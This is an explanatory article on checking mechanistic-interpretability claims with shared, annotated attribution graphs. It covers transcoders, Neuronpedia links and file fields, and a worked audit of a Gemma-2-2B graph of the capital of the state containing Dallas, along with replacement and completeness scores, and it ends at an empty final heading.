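# Checking claimed language-model mechanisms with shared, annotated attribution graphs

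## What an attribution graph shows and how the tools became public

An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal steps that led a language model to one output. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to describe in human terms how a neural network turns its input into its output. Researchers use these graphs to support mechanism claims, which are published statements that a model produces a behaviour through particular internal steps. Since May 2025, free tools have let anyone generate attribution graphs for some open-weights models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of such models, lets users annotate a graph and share it as a link. A reader who doubts a claim can then open the author's own graph, inspect its parts and often rerun the computation.

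Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) claims that the model reaches this answer partly in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, and partly through a shortcut that skips Texas. The correct answer alone could not support that claim, because a model that had only memorised a similar sentence would also answer "Austin".

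### Features and transcoders

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which handle text as tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token position, a transformer holds a long list of numbers, called activations, which two kinds of layer process in turn. Attention layers move information between positions, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information within each position. Each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, from which later layers take their input. The model finally computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and the logits determine the probabilities of the next token.

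Individual neurons in the MLP layers make poor parts for a diagram of this process because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. This is probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Interpretability researchers therefore work with features. A feature is a direction in a model's activations, found by an auxiliary network, that ideally stands for one recognisable concept or function. Many features fall short of that ideal, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues concede that the notion of a feature "remains fuzzy".

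For attribution graphs, the auxiliary network is a transcoder, which imitates a model's MLP layers using a small number of active features. An encoder takes the activations that enter an MLP layer, computes a value for every feature and sets most of those values to zero. A decoder then uses the remaining features to predict the layer's output. Training encourages both accurate predictions and few active features. The total number of features is often at least 32 times the length of the activation list, according to *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the open-source library of that name.

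A per-layer transcoder (PLT) imitates one MLP layer. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has features that take their input at one layer and contribute to the output of that layer and of every later one. Its prediction for layer ℓ is a sum over all layers up to that point:

ŷ(ℓ) = W(1→ℓ)·a(1) + W(2→ℓ)·a(2) + … + W(ℓ→ℓ)·a(ℓ)

Here a(k) holds the feature activations at layer k, and W(k→ℓ) is the decoder matrix from layer k to layer ℓ. A per-layer transcoder keeps only the last term. A computation that several layers share can therefore appear in a graph as one cross-layer feature, where per-layer transcoders would show a chain of features. Cross-layer transcoders give sparser graphs but take more compute to train, so both kinds are in use, and two graphs of the same prompt can look quite different just because they use different kinds of transcoder.

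### From the replacement model to the graph

Swapping a model's MLP layers for transcoders produces a replacement model, which is a rough copy of the original. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the paper that sets out the method, compared the two on an 18-layer test model. With the paper's largest cross-layer transcoder, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. The test excluded easy prompts, keeping only those that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. Still, a copy that gives a different answer half the time cannot explain the original's answers.

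The local replacement model closes that gap for one prompt at a time. Ameisen and colleagues run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns (how strongly each position draws on each earlier one) and the denominators its normalisation steps use to rescale activations. They hold both fixed at the recorded values in the replacement model. Then they add an error term at every layer and position, equal to the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. With these changes, the local replacement model matches the original's activations and logits exactly.

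That match holds by construction even if the transcoder is bad, because a bad transcoder gets larger error terms. It doesn't guarantee that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the match to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point but can differ from it elsewhere.

The attribution graph is a map of the local replacement model on its one prompt. It has four types of node:

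- Token nodes stand for the tokens of the prompt.
- Feature nodes stand for active features, each at a particular position, so that a feature active on two tokens appears twice.
- Error nodes stand for the error terms. They have no interpretation and no incoming edges, so the graph shows their effects and leaves their causes blank.
- Logit nodes stand for candidate next tokens. By default circuit-tracer includes the ten most likely, or fewer if fewer make up 95% of the probability.

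Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators* includes the same four types in its file format for graphs made elsewhere.

Edges run from token, feature and error nodes to feature and logit nodes. Each has a weight, which is the source's activation multiplied by a number that is fixed for the prompt:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

The input to every feature in the graph is the sum of its incoming edges. For example, with invented numbers, if a "Texas" feature has an activation of 6 and its fixed weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, the edge between them is 6 × 0.5 = 3. If the only other source contributes −1, the "say Austin" feature receives 2, and it becomes active if 2 is above its threshold.

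An ordinary transformer has no such sum. Changing one feature can alter which positions the attention layers read from as well as the information they move. Normalisation divides by a quantity that depends on all the activations, and the MLP layers are nonlinear. Replacing the MLP layers with transcoder features removes their nonlinearity from the paths between features, and freezing the attention patterns and normalisation denominators removes the other nonlinearities. The path from a source to its target then involves only addition and multiplication by constants. Doubling the source's activation would therefore double its contribution, and one backward pass gives the exact direct effect of every earlier node on a chosen target. Hanna and colleagues point out that older gradient-based methods were fast but gave only estimates.

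The edge weights are exact only for the local replacement model, on that prompt, with attention patterns held fixed. Part of w(s→t) comes from the direct path along the residual stream and is the same on every prompt. The rest passes through attention layers and changes with the attention pattern.

Freezing also means that the graph shows what information attention carries between positions, but not why attention carried it. In a worked example from *Circuit Tracing*, the 18-layer model is given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but shows hardly any influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" affects the completion mainly by steering attention, which their method leaves out. A missing path in an attribution graph is therefore weak evidence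 that the model has no such path.

Even for a short prompt, the full graph can have millions of edges, too many to read. Pruning removes the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. With the default settings of Ameisen and colleagues, it typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by 20%. Hundreds of nodes often remain, so the user pins those that seem to matter to a smaller displayed subgraph and groups nodes that seem to play the same role into a supernode with a single label. In the acronym example, three features respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts, but they share one supernode because only the word's initial D matters for this prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate this grouping but found no method that covered the cases they needed. The small diagram that accompanies most mechanism claims is therefore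 part computation and part human judgement, and a checker has to treat the two differently.

### How outsiders got access

Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* together on 27 March 2025. Readers could click through the interactive graphs, and *Circuit Tracing*, the methods paper, came with the interface code and advice on training transcoders. Checking the central claims was harder, because Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights are not public and no public implementation of the graph-building algorithm existed.

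On 29 May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced the implementation, a library now called circuit-tracer. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote it as participants in the Anthropic Fellows programme, and Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, built the web version. The release let users generate, annotate and share graphs, and test hypotheses by changing feature values. Its first examples came from two small models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B (the "B" stands for billions of parameters).

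On 13 June 2025 Neuronpedia's founder announced in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) that users of the site could type in a prompt and get a graph within seconds. They could share the graph, or an annotated subgraph, by copying its web address, which made checking by link practical. Researchers could also upload graphs they had made with other code or other models. At that point the site itself could generate graphs only for Gemma-2-2B, and users had already made almost 5,000.

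Two months later, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind published a joint report, which Lin (2025) announced on 6 August in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*. In the report, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe two further implementations, a public library from EleutherAI and an internal one at Goodfire, and say that the replications reproduced many of the original findings. This is decent evidence that the method does not depend on one company's code. It is weaker evidence about large models, since the replications used small ones, whose behaviours the report calls less "exciting". Anthropic researchers also helped write the report, so it is not fully independent. Around the same time, circuit-tracer gained support for cross-layer transcoders, and Neuronpedia added graphs for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and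 a way to change features directly from a Gemma graph.

The tools have since gained features and support for more models. In November 2025, Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* introduced a "Remix" button, which regenerates a graph with an edited prompt or, for Gemma-2-2B, with the other kind of transcoder. In January 2026, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues reported in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that circuit-tracer could now handle any model in the Transformers model library once a user had written a short mapping for it. The model still needs transcoders, and training them is the expensive part. The second version of Google's *Gemma Scope* collection already included transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, and Neuronpedia began to offer Gemma 3 graphs.

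In April 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that partly address the attention problem. The graphs are built on work by OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University. They add a fifth node type, for attention, to the four in the standard graph, and they list which pairs of features caused one position to attend to another.

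The most complete list of ready-made transcoders is on the *circuit-tracer* page of PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The list below is from version 0.5.0, as of May 2026. That package comes from a fork, a separately maintained copy of the main code, so anyone planning to work on a particular model should confirm that model's entry in the main repository.

| Model family | Sizes | Transcoders |
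|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 (Google) | 2B | Per-layer; cross-layer with 426,000 or 2.5 million features |
| Llama-3.2 (Meta) | 1B | Per-layer; cross-layer |
| Qwen-3 (Alibaba) | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B | Per-layer |
| GPT-OSS (OpenAI) | 20B | Cross-layer |
| Gemma-3 (Google) | 270M to 27B | Per-layer |

A model that loads in the library may not be available for graphing in a browser. Neuronpedia's announcements of browser graphs cover Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-4B, Gemma 3 and Qwen3-1.7B. For work on one's own machine, Hanna and colleagues recommend a graphics card with at least 15 GB of memory for Gemma-2-2B and up to 40 GB for larger models. In October 2026, Neuronpedia's home page listed many other models, including Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but a listing means only that the site has some data on a model, not that it can graph it. On 31 August 2026, *Introducing* (Lin, 2026) presented a new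 engine built to run all of Neuronpedia's production work, including circuit tracing, so a graph from 2025 and its regeneration today may come from different code.

### Three things a checker may want to establish

Checking a mechanism claim can mean more than one thing, and disputes about these graphs are easier to settle when people say which kind of check they mean.

A checker may want to know whether the same model, transcoders, prompt and settings reproduce the nodes and edges of the published graph. This check is often a formality, but published descriptions can be wrong. Hanna and colleagues write that they used the 2.5-million-feature cross-layer transcoders to make their Dallas graph for Gemma-2-2B. The graph they link to seems to be a different one, because Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer* lists it under the per-layer transcoders from Gemma Scope. Anyone who followed the text would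 probably get a graph that does not match the linked one, but the mismatch would not mean that the underlying claim is wrong.

It is harder to check whether a graph has been interpreted correctly. Someone can regenerate a graph exactly even if the feature labeled "Texas" responds to something else, or a supernode groups features that do different jobs. Even with correct labels, the graph describes the local replacement model, while the claim is about the original model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues therefore treat their graphs as sources of hypotheses, which they test by intervention, setting features to chosen values in the original model and observing what changes. Lin, writing about such tests on Neuronpedia, calls a successful one strong evidence but does not call it proof.

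An attribution graph covers a single input, so a claim based on one may not hold for other prompts. The five-organisation report calls such graphs "execution traces". In the report's example, a graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but cannot directly show how it adds two numbers in general. Generalising from published graphs is riskier still because the cases are selected. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published cases as "existence proofs" drawn from a biased sample. Their best-known finding is that Claude 3.5 Haiku picks a rhyme word before it writes the line, but they found the features that support this in about half of the poems they examined. They could not tell whether the model had not planned ahead in the other half or their transcoder had missed the features.

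A claim can pass any one of these checks and fail another. Regenerating a graph exactly is no evidence that its labels are correct, and a correct reading of one prompt may describe a route that the model rarely uses. A claim about how a model usually behaves can also be true even if the graph offered for it is mislabelled or cannot be reproduced.

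## Reading a shared link: what it records and what it omits

A Neuronpedia link to an annotated graph records the author's annotations in the web address, which lists the pinned nodes, the supernodes and the supernodes' labels. The address also points to a graph file on the site, which contains the prompt, the activations and the edge weights. Hanna and colleagues write that the address contains all the information about a circuit, but this is true only of the annotations, so a checker needs to read both the address and the file.

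The Dallas link in their paper is good practice. It opens a graph of Gemma-2-2B completing "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph has few enough nodes to decode by hand, and it does not quite match the paper.

### The address

Web addresses encode punctuation (a comma becomes %2C, for example), so the Dallas link looks like gibberish until someone runs it through a URL decoder. The part before the question mark then names the model, `gemma-2-2b`, and the part after it has five parameters:

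- `slug` is `gemma-fact-dallas-austin`, the graph's name on the site. Creators can choose their own slugs, so a slug is poor evidence of what a graph contains.
- `pruningThreshold` is 0.6. It controls how many of the graph's nodes the page displays.
- `densityThreshold` is 1. Judging by the name, this setting hides features that are active on a large share of all text, in which case a value of 1 hides none.
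- `pinnedIds` lists 26 pinned nodes.
- `supernodes` lists five groups, each as a label followed by its nodes. Together they hold 19 of the 26 pinned nodes.

The pruning threshold is a share of influence on the output. According to Neuronpedia's file-format instructions, pruning keeps the smallest set of nodes whose combined influence reaches the threshold. In a hypothetical graph whose four nodes have 40%, 25%, 20% and 15% of the influence, a threshold of 0.6 keeps the first two nodes and 0.8 keeps the first three.

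The default threshold in circuit-tracer is 0.8, according to the library's PyPI page, so the Dallas link opens with a sparser view than the default. Readers can raise the threshold to see more nodes, but only those in the file, and its creator may have pruned the graph before uploading it. The paper's other link opens a graph for the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", with a threshold of 0.7. If one graph looks busier than the other, the settings may be the only reason.

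The address stores the annotations, so a link in a published paper keeps the pins and labels the authors had when they copied it, even if they later regroup the nodes. The graph file can still change, and the address contains no checksum, so a reader cannot tell from the link alone whether the graph behind the slug is still the one the authors saw. Anyone can also edit a label in the address, for example from "Texas" to "Ohio", and pass on a link that opens the same graph with the new label. For this reason, it is safer to take the link from the paper itself than from a repost.

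### The node identifiers

A feature's identifier consists of its layer, index in the transcoder and token position. For example, `21_5943_10` is feature 5943 of layer 21 at position 10. All three numbers start from zero, and position 0 is a marker that opens the text. In the Dallas prompt, "Fact" is at position 1, "capital" at 4, "state" at 7, "Dallas" at 9 and "is" at 10.

A token node's ID starts with E, for embedding (the list of numbers that a model looks up for each token). In `E_26865_9`, the ID for the "Dallas" node, 26865 is the token's place in the model's vocabulary and 9 is its position in the prompt.

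Logit nodes are easy to mistake for features. The first pin in the Dallas link, `27_22605_10`, cannot be feature 22605 of layer 27, because Gemma-2-2B has only 26 layers, numbered 0 to 25. A circuit-tracer user's Effective Altruism Forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, reports that numbering and a highest feature index of 16,382 for the Gemma Scope transcoders. The Spanish link has a similar pin, `27_143831_6`. Hanna and colleagues used Gemma Scope transcoders for that graph, so 143831 cannot be a feature index. Both pins are at the last position of their prompts, where the model predicts the next token.

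The 27 must therefore be a code for the output, equal to the number of layers plus one, so it should differ in models with a different number of layers. The middle number must be a vocabulary entry, presumably "Austin" in the Dallas graph. A script that extracts features from links needs to filter out these nodes, or it will try to steer a feature that does not exist.

Decoded this way, the 26 pins are 22 feature nodes, three token nodes and one logit node. None appears to be an error node.

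| Label in the link | Token | Pinned nodes (layer/feature) |
|---|---|---|
| capital | "capital" | 1/1000, 3/13984, 4/7671, 6/4662, 15/4494 |
| state | "state" | 0/13727, 6/4012 |
| Texas | "Dallas" | 4/13154, 7/6861, 14/2268, 16/25, 19/7477, 20/15589 |
| preposition followed by place name | "is" | 18/6101, 19/1445 |
| capital cities / say a capital city | "is" | 7/691, 16/4298, 17/7178, 21/5943 |
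| Features with no label | "is" | 18/8959, 20/15589, 23/12237 |
| Tokens with no label | "capital", "state", "Dallas" | Token nodes |
| Logit with no label | "is" | Logit node |

The features' positions make the claim more specific than "Dallas, then Texas, then Austin". All six Texas features are on the word "Dallas", while the features for naming a capital city are on "is". If the labels are right, the model works out the state while it processes "Dallas", and attention then carries the result to the last position. A checker can test this version more precisely, for example by steering Texas features at only one of the two positions.

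Feature 20/15589 appears twice because it is active on two tokens. On "Dallas" it belongs to the Texas supernode, but on "is" it is pinned without belonging to any supernode. Whoever annotated the graph may have thought the feature played a different role there, or may not have got round to grouping it.

### The graph file

Neuronpedia stores graphs as JSON, a text format made up of named fields. Its schema, which defines the required and optional fields, requires four blocks: `metadata`, `qParams`, `nodes` and `links`. The `links` block lists the edges, each with a source, a target and a weight. The `metadata` block requires only the slug, the model's name, the prompt and the list of tokens. Everything else a checker would want to know about how the graph was made is optional.

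| Information | Where the file stores it | Required? | In the Dallas address? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | `scan` | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt and tokens | `prompt`, `prompt_tokens` | Yes | No |
| Transcoders | `source_urls`, `feature_details` | No | No |
| Software and version | `generator` | No | No |
| Generation settings | `generation_settings` | No | No |
| Pruning before upload | `pruning_settings` | No | No |
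| Pins and supernodes | `qParams` | No | Yes |
| Labels of single nodes | `clerp`, in each node | Yes, but may be blank | No |
| Edge weights | `links` | Yes | No |
| Feature activations | `activation`, in each node | No | No |
| Free-text notes | `description` | No | No |
| Intervention results | No field | – | No |

The most serious of these gaps is the missing name of the transcoder. Feature indexes are arbitrary, so feature 5943 of layer 21 in one transcoder is unrelated to feature 5943 of layer 21 in another. Without the transcoder's name, a reader can't tell which features the identifiers in a link refer to. According to the schema, the `scan` field indicates both the model and the transcoders, but Neuronpedia uses it only for the model.

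In practice, the `feature_details` field often provides decent evidence of which transcoders the author used. A graph page can show what a feature responds to only if the file names a source for that information, either a collection on Neuronpedia or files on the author's own server. So if clicking on a node brings up example texts, the file must name a source. However, an uploader can name the wrong collection, and the page will then show convincing examples for the wrong features.

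The generation settings affect which nodes the graph can contain. The schema suggests four: the maximum number of logit nodes, the share of probability those nodes should cover, the batch size and the maximum number of feature nodes, which defaults to 7,500 in circuit-tracer. Longer prompts have more active features, as Hanna and colleagues point out, so this last limit can leave some out before any pruning. If the file omits the limit, a checker cannot tell whether a feature is missing because it was inactive or because the limit excluded it.

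If a file includes the optional `activation` field, a reader can divide an edge's weight by the source feature's activation to recover the fixed strength of the connection. Without that field, the reader cannot tell whether an edge is strong because the feature was very active or because the connection is strong.

Feature numbers in the file can look wrong even when they are right. When a file uses Neuronpedia's own feature pages, its `feature` field must combine the layer ℓ and the index i into a single number, with a formula called Cantor pairing:

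feature = (ℓ + i)(ℓ + i + 1)/2 + i

For layer 21 and index 5,943, the sum ℓ + i is 5,964, and the formula gives 17,787,630 + 5,943 = 17,793,573. The reverse calculation starts with the largest whole number n for which n(n + 1)/2 is no greater than the feature number, in this case 5,964. Subtracting n(n + 1)/2 from the feature number gives the index, 5,943, and subtracting the index from n gives the layer, 21. Files that take their feature details from other sources may have the plain index in the same field, so a checker comparing two files should first convert both to the same form.

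### Labels, notes and saved subgraphs

The `qParams` block holds one saved state of the annotated subgraph, including the pins, the supernodes and the node the user last clicked. Its `sg_pos` field probably stores the subgraph's layout. The Dallas link has no `sg_pos` parameter, so a reader may see the diagram arranged differently from the one in the paper.

The schema sets no rules for what a supernode must contain. It has no field for the reason behind a grouping or for how confident the author was. The site's validator checks a file against the schema and, as Lin describes it, also points out optional fields the author could add. The validator checks only the form of the file, so a graph with nonsensical labels can pass.

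The page shows two kinds of label, but only the supernode labels, which are stored in the address, are certain to come from the graph's author. The short descriptions that appear when a reader hovers over a feature usually come from a language model that Neuronpedia ran over the feature's data, and they can change. Neuronpedia lists two machine-written descriptions for feature 21/5943: "a mix of location names, political words, and parts of code", from an older method, and "cities", from a newer one. In June 2025, Lin made the newer method's descriptions the default for layers 16 to 25 of the Gemma Scope transcoders. Half of the 22 feature nodes in the Dallas link are in those layers. An author who labelled such a graph before the change would have seen different text beside the same nodes.

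Neuronpedia also has Save and Load buttons, which let users store a subgraph on the site and return to it. A copied link records only the subgraph on the screen, so if an author has saved a second grouping of the same nodes, readers will not find it through that link.

Recent files can contain more than the 2025 ones. For the Qwen3-1.7B graphs with attention nodes on Neuronpedia, the schema has optional fields for what drove the attention. It also keeps the names of contributing nodes that pruning removed from the main graph. The Dallas file describes a standard graph, so it has none of this information.

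### What neither the address nor the file records

Users can steer Gemma-2-2B features from the graph page, but the schema has no field for what they changed or how the output changed. When Lin introduced steering on the site, he showed the results for a Dallas graph in pictures and a video. Hanna and colleagues suppressed the Texas features, amplified features for California and got "Sacramento", but they describe this test only in their paper. The California features came from a second graph, for a prompt about Oakland, and the paper does not link to that graph. A reader can take the Texas features from the Dallas link but has to find the California ones again.

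The schema also has no place for groupings that the author tried and rejected, which is why the ungrouped copy of feature 20/15589 is hard to interpret. It does not record the order in which the author explored the graph, either. The author has usually made many choices before sharing a link. Birardi (2025), in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, estimates that analysing the graph of a single prompt can take an experienced person about two hours, but the link records only the final result. An author who expected to find a Texas step and searched until six features fitted would produce the same link as one who noticed the six features without looking for them.

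Birardi's own method leaves a better record because a program runs related prompts through the model and groups features that respond to them in similar ways. A person only approves the list of concepts, and the program logs its settings, according to the LessWrong post of the same title. Another researcher can rerun the grouping rule and check whether it yields the same groups, which isn't possible with supernodes made by hand.

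Authors who group by hand can record more than the schema specifies. The `description` field takes free text, and the schema explicitly allows users to add their own entries to the generation settings and does not forbid extra fields elsewhere. Two sentences in the description about which features the author steered, by how much and with what result would save a checker much guesswork.

### Checking the Dallas link against its own paper

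Neuronpedia lists the Dallas graph under Gemma Scope, not under the 2.5-million-feature transcoders named in the paper. The listing could be wrong, but the identifiers in the address suggest that it is right. Gemma Scope's transcoders have about 16,000 features per layer.

The cross-layer transcoders in Hanna and Piotrowski's Neuronpedia collection, *Circuit Tracer Transcoders*, have about 98,000 features per layer, or roughly 2.5 million over 26 layers. Feature indexes can therefore be much higher than 16,000, and Neuronpedia lists a "Dallas" feature with the index 92499. The 22 feature nodes in the Dallas link represent 21 distinct features, and the highest index among them is 15589. If active features were spread evenly over the 98,000 places, the chance that all 21 would fall in the lowest sixth would be (1/6)²¹, or about 1 in 22 quadrillion. Real features may be spread less evenly, but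 no plausible unevenness would make the 2.5-million-feature explanation likely.

The indexes cannot rule out every cross-layer transcoder, because the smaller cross-layer set for Gemma-2-2B, with 426,000 features, also has about 16,000 per layer. In the Dallas link, feature 21/5943 belongs to the supernode "capital cities / say a capital city". Neuronpedia's newer method describes the feature with the same layer and index in the Gemma Scope collection as "cities". If the graph came from the smaller cross-layer set, its feature 21/5943 would be a different feature that happened to have a similar meaning. One match could be a coincidence, but together with the listing it makes Gemma Scope by far the most likely source of the linked graph.

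The Spanish graph is a useful comparison because the paper says it uses the Gemma Scope transcoders. Its link has 29 feature nodes, with a highest index of 15763. The two links look alike in this respect, as expected if both graphs use the same collection.

A possible innocent explanation is that the authors repeated the analysis with newer transcoders and kept the link to the old graph. This is a guess, but the dates suggest it. When the tools came out in May 2025, Anthropic said that its Gemma graphs used transcoders from the Gemma Scope project. Neuronpedia's *Gemma-2-2B* page gives August 2025 as the release date of the cross-layer collection, and the paper appeared in November. If the graph's creator filled in the file's optional `create_time_ms` and `source_urls` fields, those could confirm the graph's age and its transcoders. Only the authors can say which transcoders they used for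 the figure and the intervention.

The paper also gives two versions of the prompt. The text and the figure caption have "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", while the bar chart of the intervention results has "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in". The linked graph uses the text's version, as Neuronpedia's listing of the tokens confirms. The positions of the graph's groups also match that version, with "capital" at position 4, "state" at position 7 and "Texas" at position 9, which is the position of "Dallas". In the chart's version, those positions hold "state", "has" and "capital", and "Dallas" is at position 6. The graph's length doesn't distinguish the two versions, because both should come to 11 positions, counting the opening marker.

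The chart is therefore either mislabelled or based on a different prompt from the graph. It shows a 44.1% probability for "Austin" before the intervention, so a checker can run both versions of the prompt and see which produces that number.

If the Texas step did appear with both kinds of transcoder, the paper's claim is stronger than it looks. The mismatch over transcoders can still mislead anyone who tries to repeat the intervention. Hanna and colleagues recommend taking features from the link's address and steering them in code. Someone who loads the 2.5-million-feature transcoders named in the text, but copies feature 20/15589 from the link, will steer an unrelated feature. The software will not give an error, because 15589 is a valid index in both collections. "Austin" may well remain the top answer, and the checker could wrongly conclude that the Texas features do nothing.

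## Judging how much of the computation the graph covers

None of the 26 pinned nodes in the Dallas link is an error node. A checker can infer little from this about the errors in the full graph, because an author has no reason to pin a node that has no interpretation. The full graph can leave most of the answer unexplained even when the pinned subgraph contains no error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues define two measures of how much a graph explains, the replacement score and the completeness score. Both depend on a quantity called influence, and anyone with the full list of edge weights can calculate influence and both scores.

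### Calculating influence

An edge weight measures only the direct effect of one node on another. A token can also affect the output through a feature or a chain of features, and influence adds up the effects along all these paths.

Take an invented graph with one token, one feature, one logit and two error nodes. The logit receives 7 from the feature and −3 from a late error node. The feature receives 4 from the token and 1 from an early error node. The calculation has three steps:

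1. Take the absolute value of every edge weight, so that −3 becomes 3.
2. Divide each node's incoming weights by their sum. The logit now receives 0.7 from the feature and 0.3 from the late error node, and the feature receives 0.8 from the token and 0.2 from the early error node. These shares form a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source.
3. Multiply the shares along every path and add up the paths between each pair of nodes.

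The third step has a compact form:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Here I is the identity matrix, A covers paths of one edge, A² covers paths of two edges, and so on. The sum ends because edges only run forward through the model. In the toy graph, no path has more than two edges.

| Node | Path to the logit | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Token | 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Late error node | 0.3 | 0.30 |
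| Early error node | 0.2 × 0.7 | 0.14 |

If a graph has several logit nodes, each node's influence is an average over them, weighted by the probability of each logit's token.

Taking absolute values hides whether a node raises or lowers the logit. The late error node lowers the logit, but it has as much influence as a node that raises it by 3. The pseudocode published by Ameisen and colleagues takes absolute values, but they also mention the option of setting negative weights to zero. In the toy graph, the feature would then supply all of the logit's input and the late error node would have no influence.

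Influence describes the local replacement model, so it could be a poor guide to the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by switching off each feature in turn on 20 prompts and measuring the effects. A feature's influence predicted the change in the output better than its activation or its direct edge to the logit did. For pairs of features, influence and measured effect had a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This is good enough for deciding which nodes to look at first, though influence will rank some of them wrongly.

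### From influence to the two scores

Followed backwards from the logit, every path ends at a token or an error node, because only those have no inputs. The replacement score is the tokens' share of the influence at these end points:

replacement = 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.30 + 0.14) = 0.56

In an unpruned graph, the denominator is 1 because the shares at every node add up to 1. This matches Ameisen and colleagues' remark that the total influence of the tokens in an unpruned graph is exactly the replacement score.

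Error nodes lower the score because they start paths of their own. They have no inputs, so no path from a token can pass through one. Short definitions of the score can mislead on this point. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), a paper on transcoder design, describes the score as the fraction of path influence from the tokens to the logit that passes only through non-error nodes. Taken literally, that fraction would be 100% in every graph.

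The completeness score is an average over nodes. For each logit or feature node, it takes the share of the input that comes from tokens and features, and weights that share by the node's influence on the output. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), which applies both scores to whole conversations, gives this definition and credits it to Ameisen and Lindsey. In the toy graph, the logit has a weight of 1 and gets 0.7 of its input from non-error nodes. The feature has a weight of 0.7 and gets 0.8:

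completeness = (1 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.8) / (1 + 0.7) = 1.26 / 1.7 ≈ 0.74

The completeness score depends on which nodes are averaged. The same graph would score 0.84 if a program also included token and error nodes and counted them as fully explained because they have no inputs. Scores from different programs may therefore not be comparable.

Completeness gives partial credit for each step, while the replacement score counts only paths that lead all the way back to a token. The two scores can differ widely. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al.) reports a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder, and 0.78 and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders.

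Path length probably explains most of that gap. On another prompt, the average path from token to logit had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. If each step kept the share of influence that the completeness scores suggest, the tokens would account for about 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 of the influence with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40 with the per-layer ones. This rough calculation mixes two prompts, but its results are close to the reported scores.

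On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", for example, the per-layer graph has a path of length 7 made up only of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph collapses into features at layer 1. The collapse makes the graph easier to read and leaves fewer places for errors to enter. But it also hides a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. If the original model has that chain too, the cross-layer graph is less faithful than the per-layer graph, despite its better score.

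The Dallas graph most likely uses per-layer transcoders, so a low replacement score would not be surprising and would not by itself be evidence against the claim.

### What pruning does to the scores

Pruning ranks nodes by influence. The four influences in the toy graph add up to 1.70, of which the feature has 41%, the token 33%, the late error node 18% and the early one 8%. The pseudocode in *Circuit Tracing* keeps nodes as long as the running total stays within the threshold. At the default of 0.8, it would keep the feature and the token, which together have 74%. Under Neuronpedia's description, the kept nodes must reach the threshold, so the late error node would stay too. This difference of one node hardly matters in a graph with hundreds of nodes.

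The next step prunes edges. An edge's score is its normalised weight multiplied by the influence of its target, and by default circuit-tracer keeps the edges that make up 98% of the total score, according to Hanna and colleagues. Ameisen and colleagues say that the two steps together typically cut the number of edges by a factor of about 500.

A fair score for a pruned graph counts whatever pruning removed as error. Otherwise, if someone kept only the toy graph's feature and token and recalculated the replacement score, it would be a perfect 1, because both error nodes would be gone. In the five-organisation report of August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues count the removed features as error by adding each one's output to the error node at the same layer and position. They add the outputs before taking absolute values, so removed features with opposite effects partly cancel out. If a graph's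 creator pruned it before uploading, the file lacks the weights needed for this calculation.

Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph of an acronym prompt at four thresholds and scored each version:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Removing the first 99 nodes lowered completeness by only 0.04, while removing the last 28 lowered it by 0.12. A threshold of 0.8 left a completeness of 0.70 here, so the threshold should not be read as a measure of coverage. The Dallas link opens at a threshold of 0.6, which is lower than any in this table.

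### Why no single score is enough

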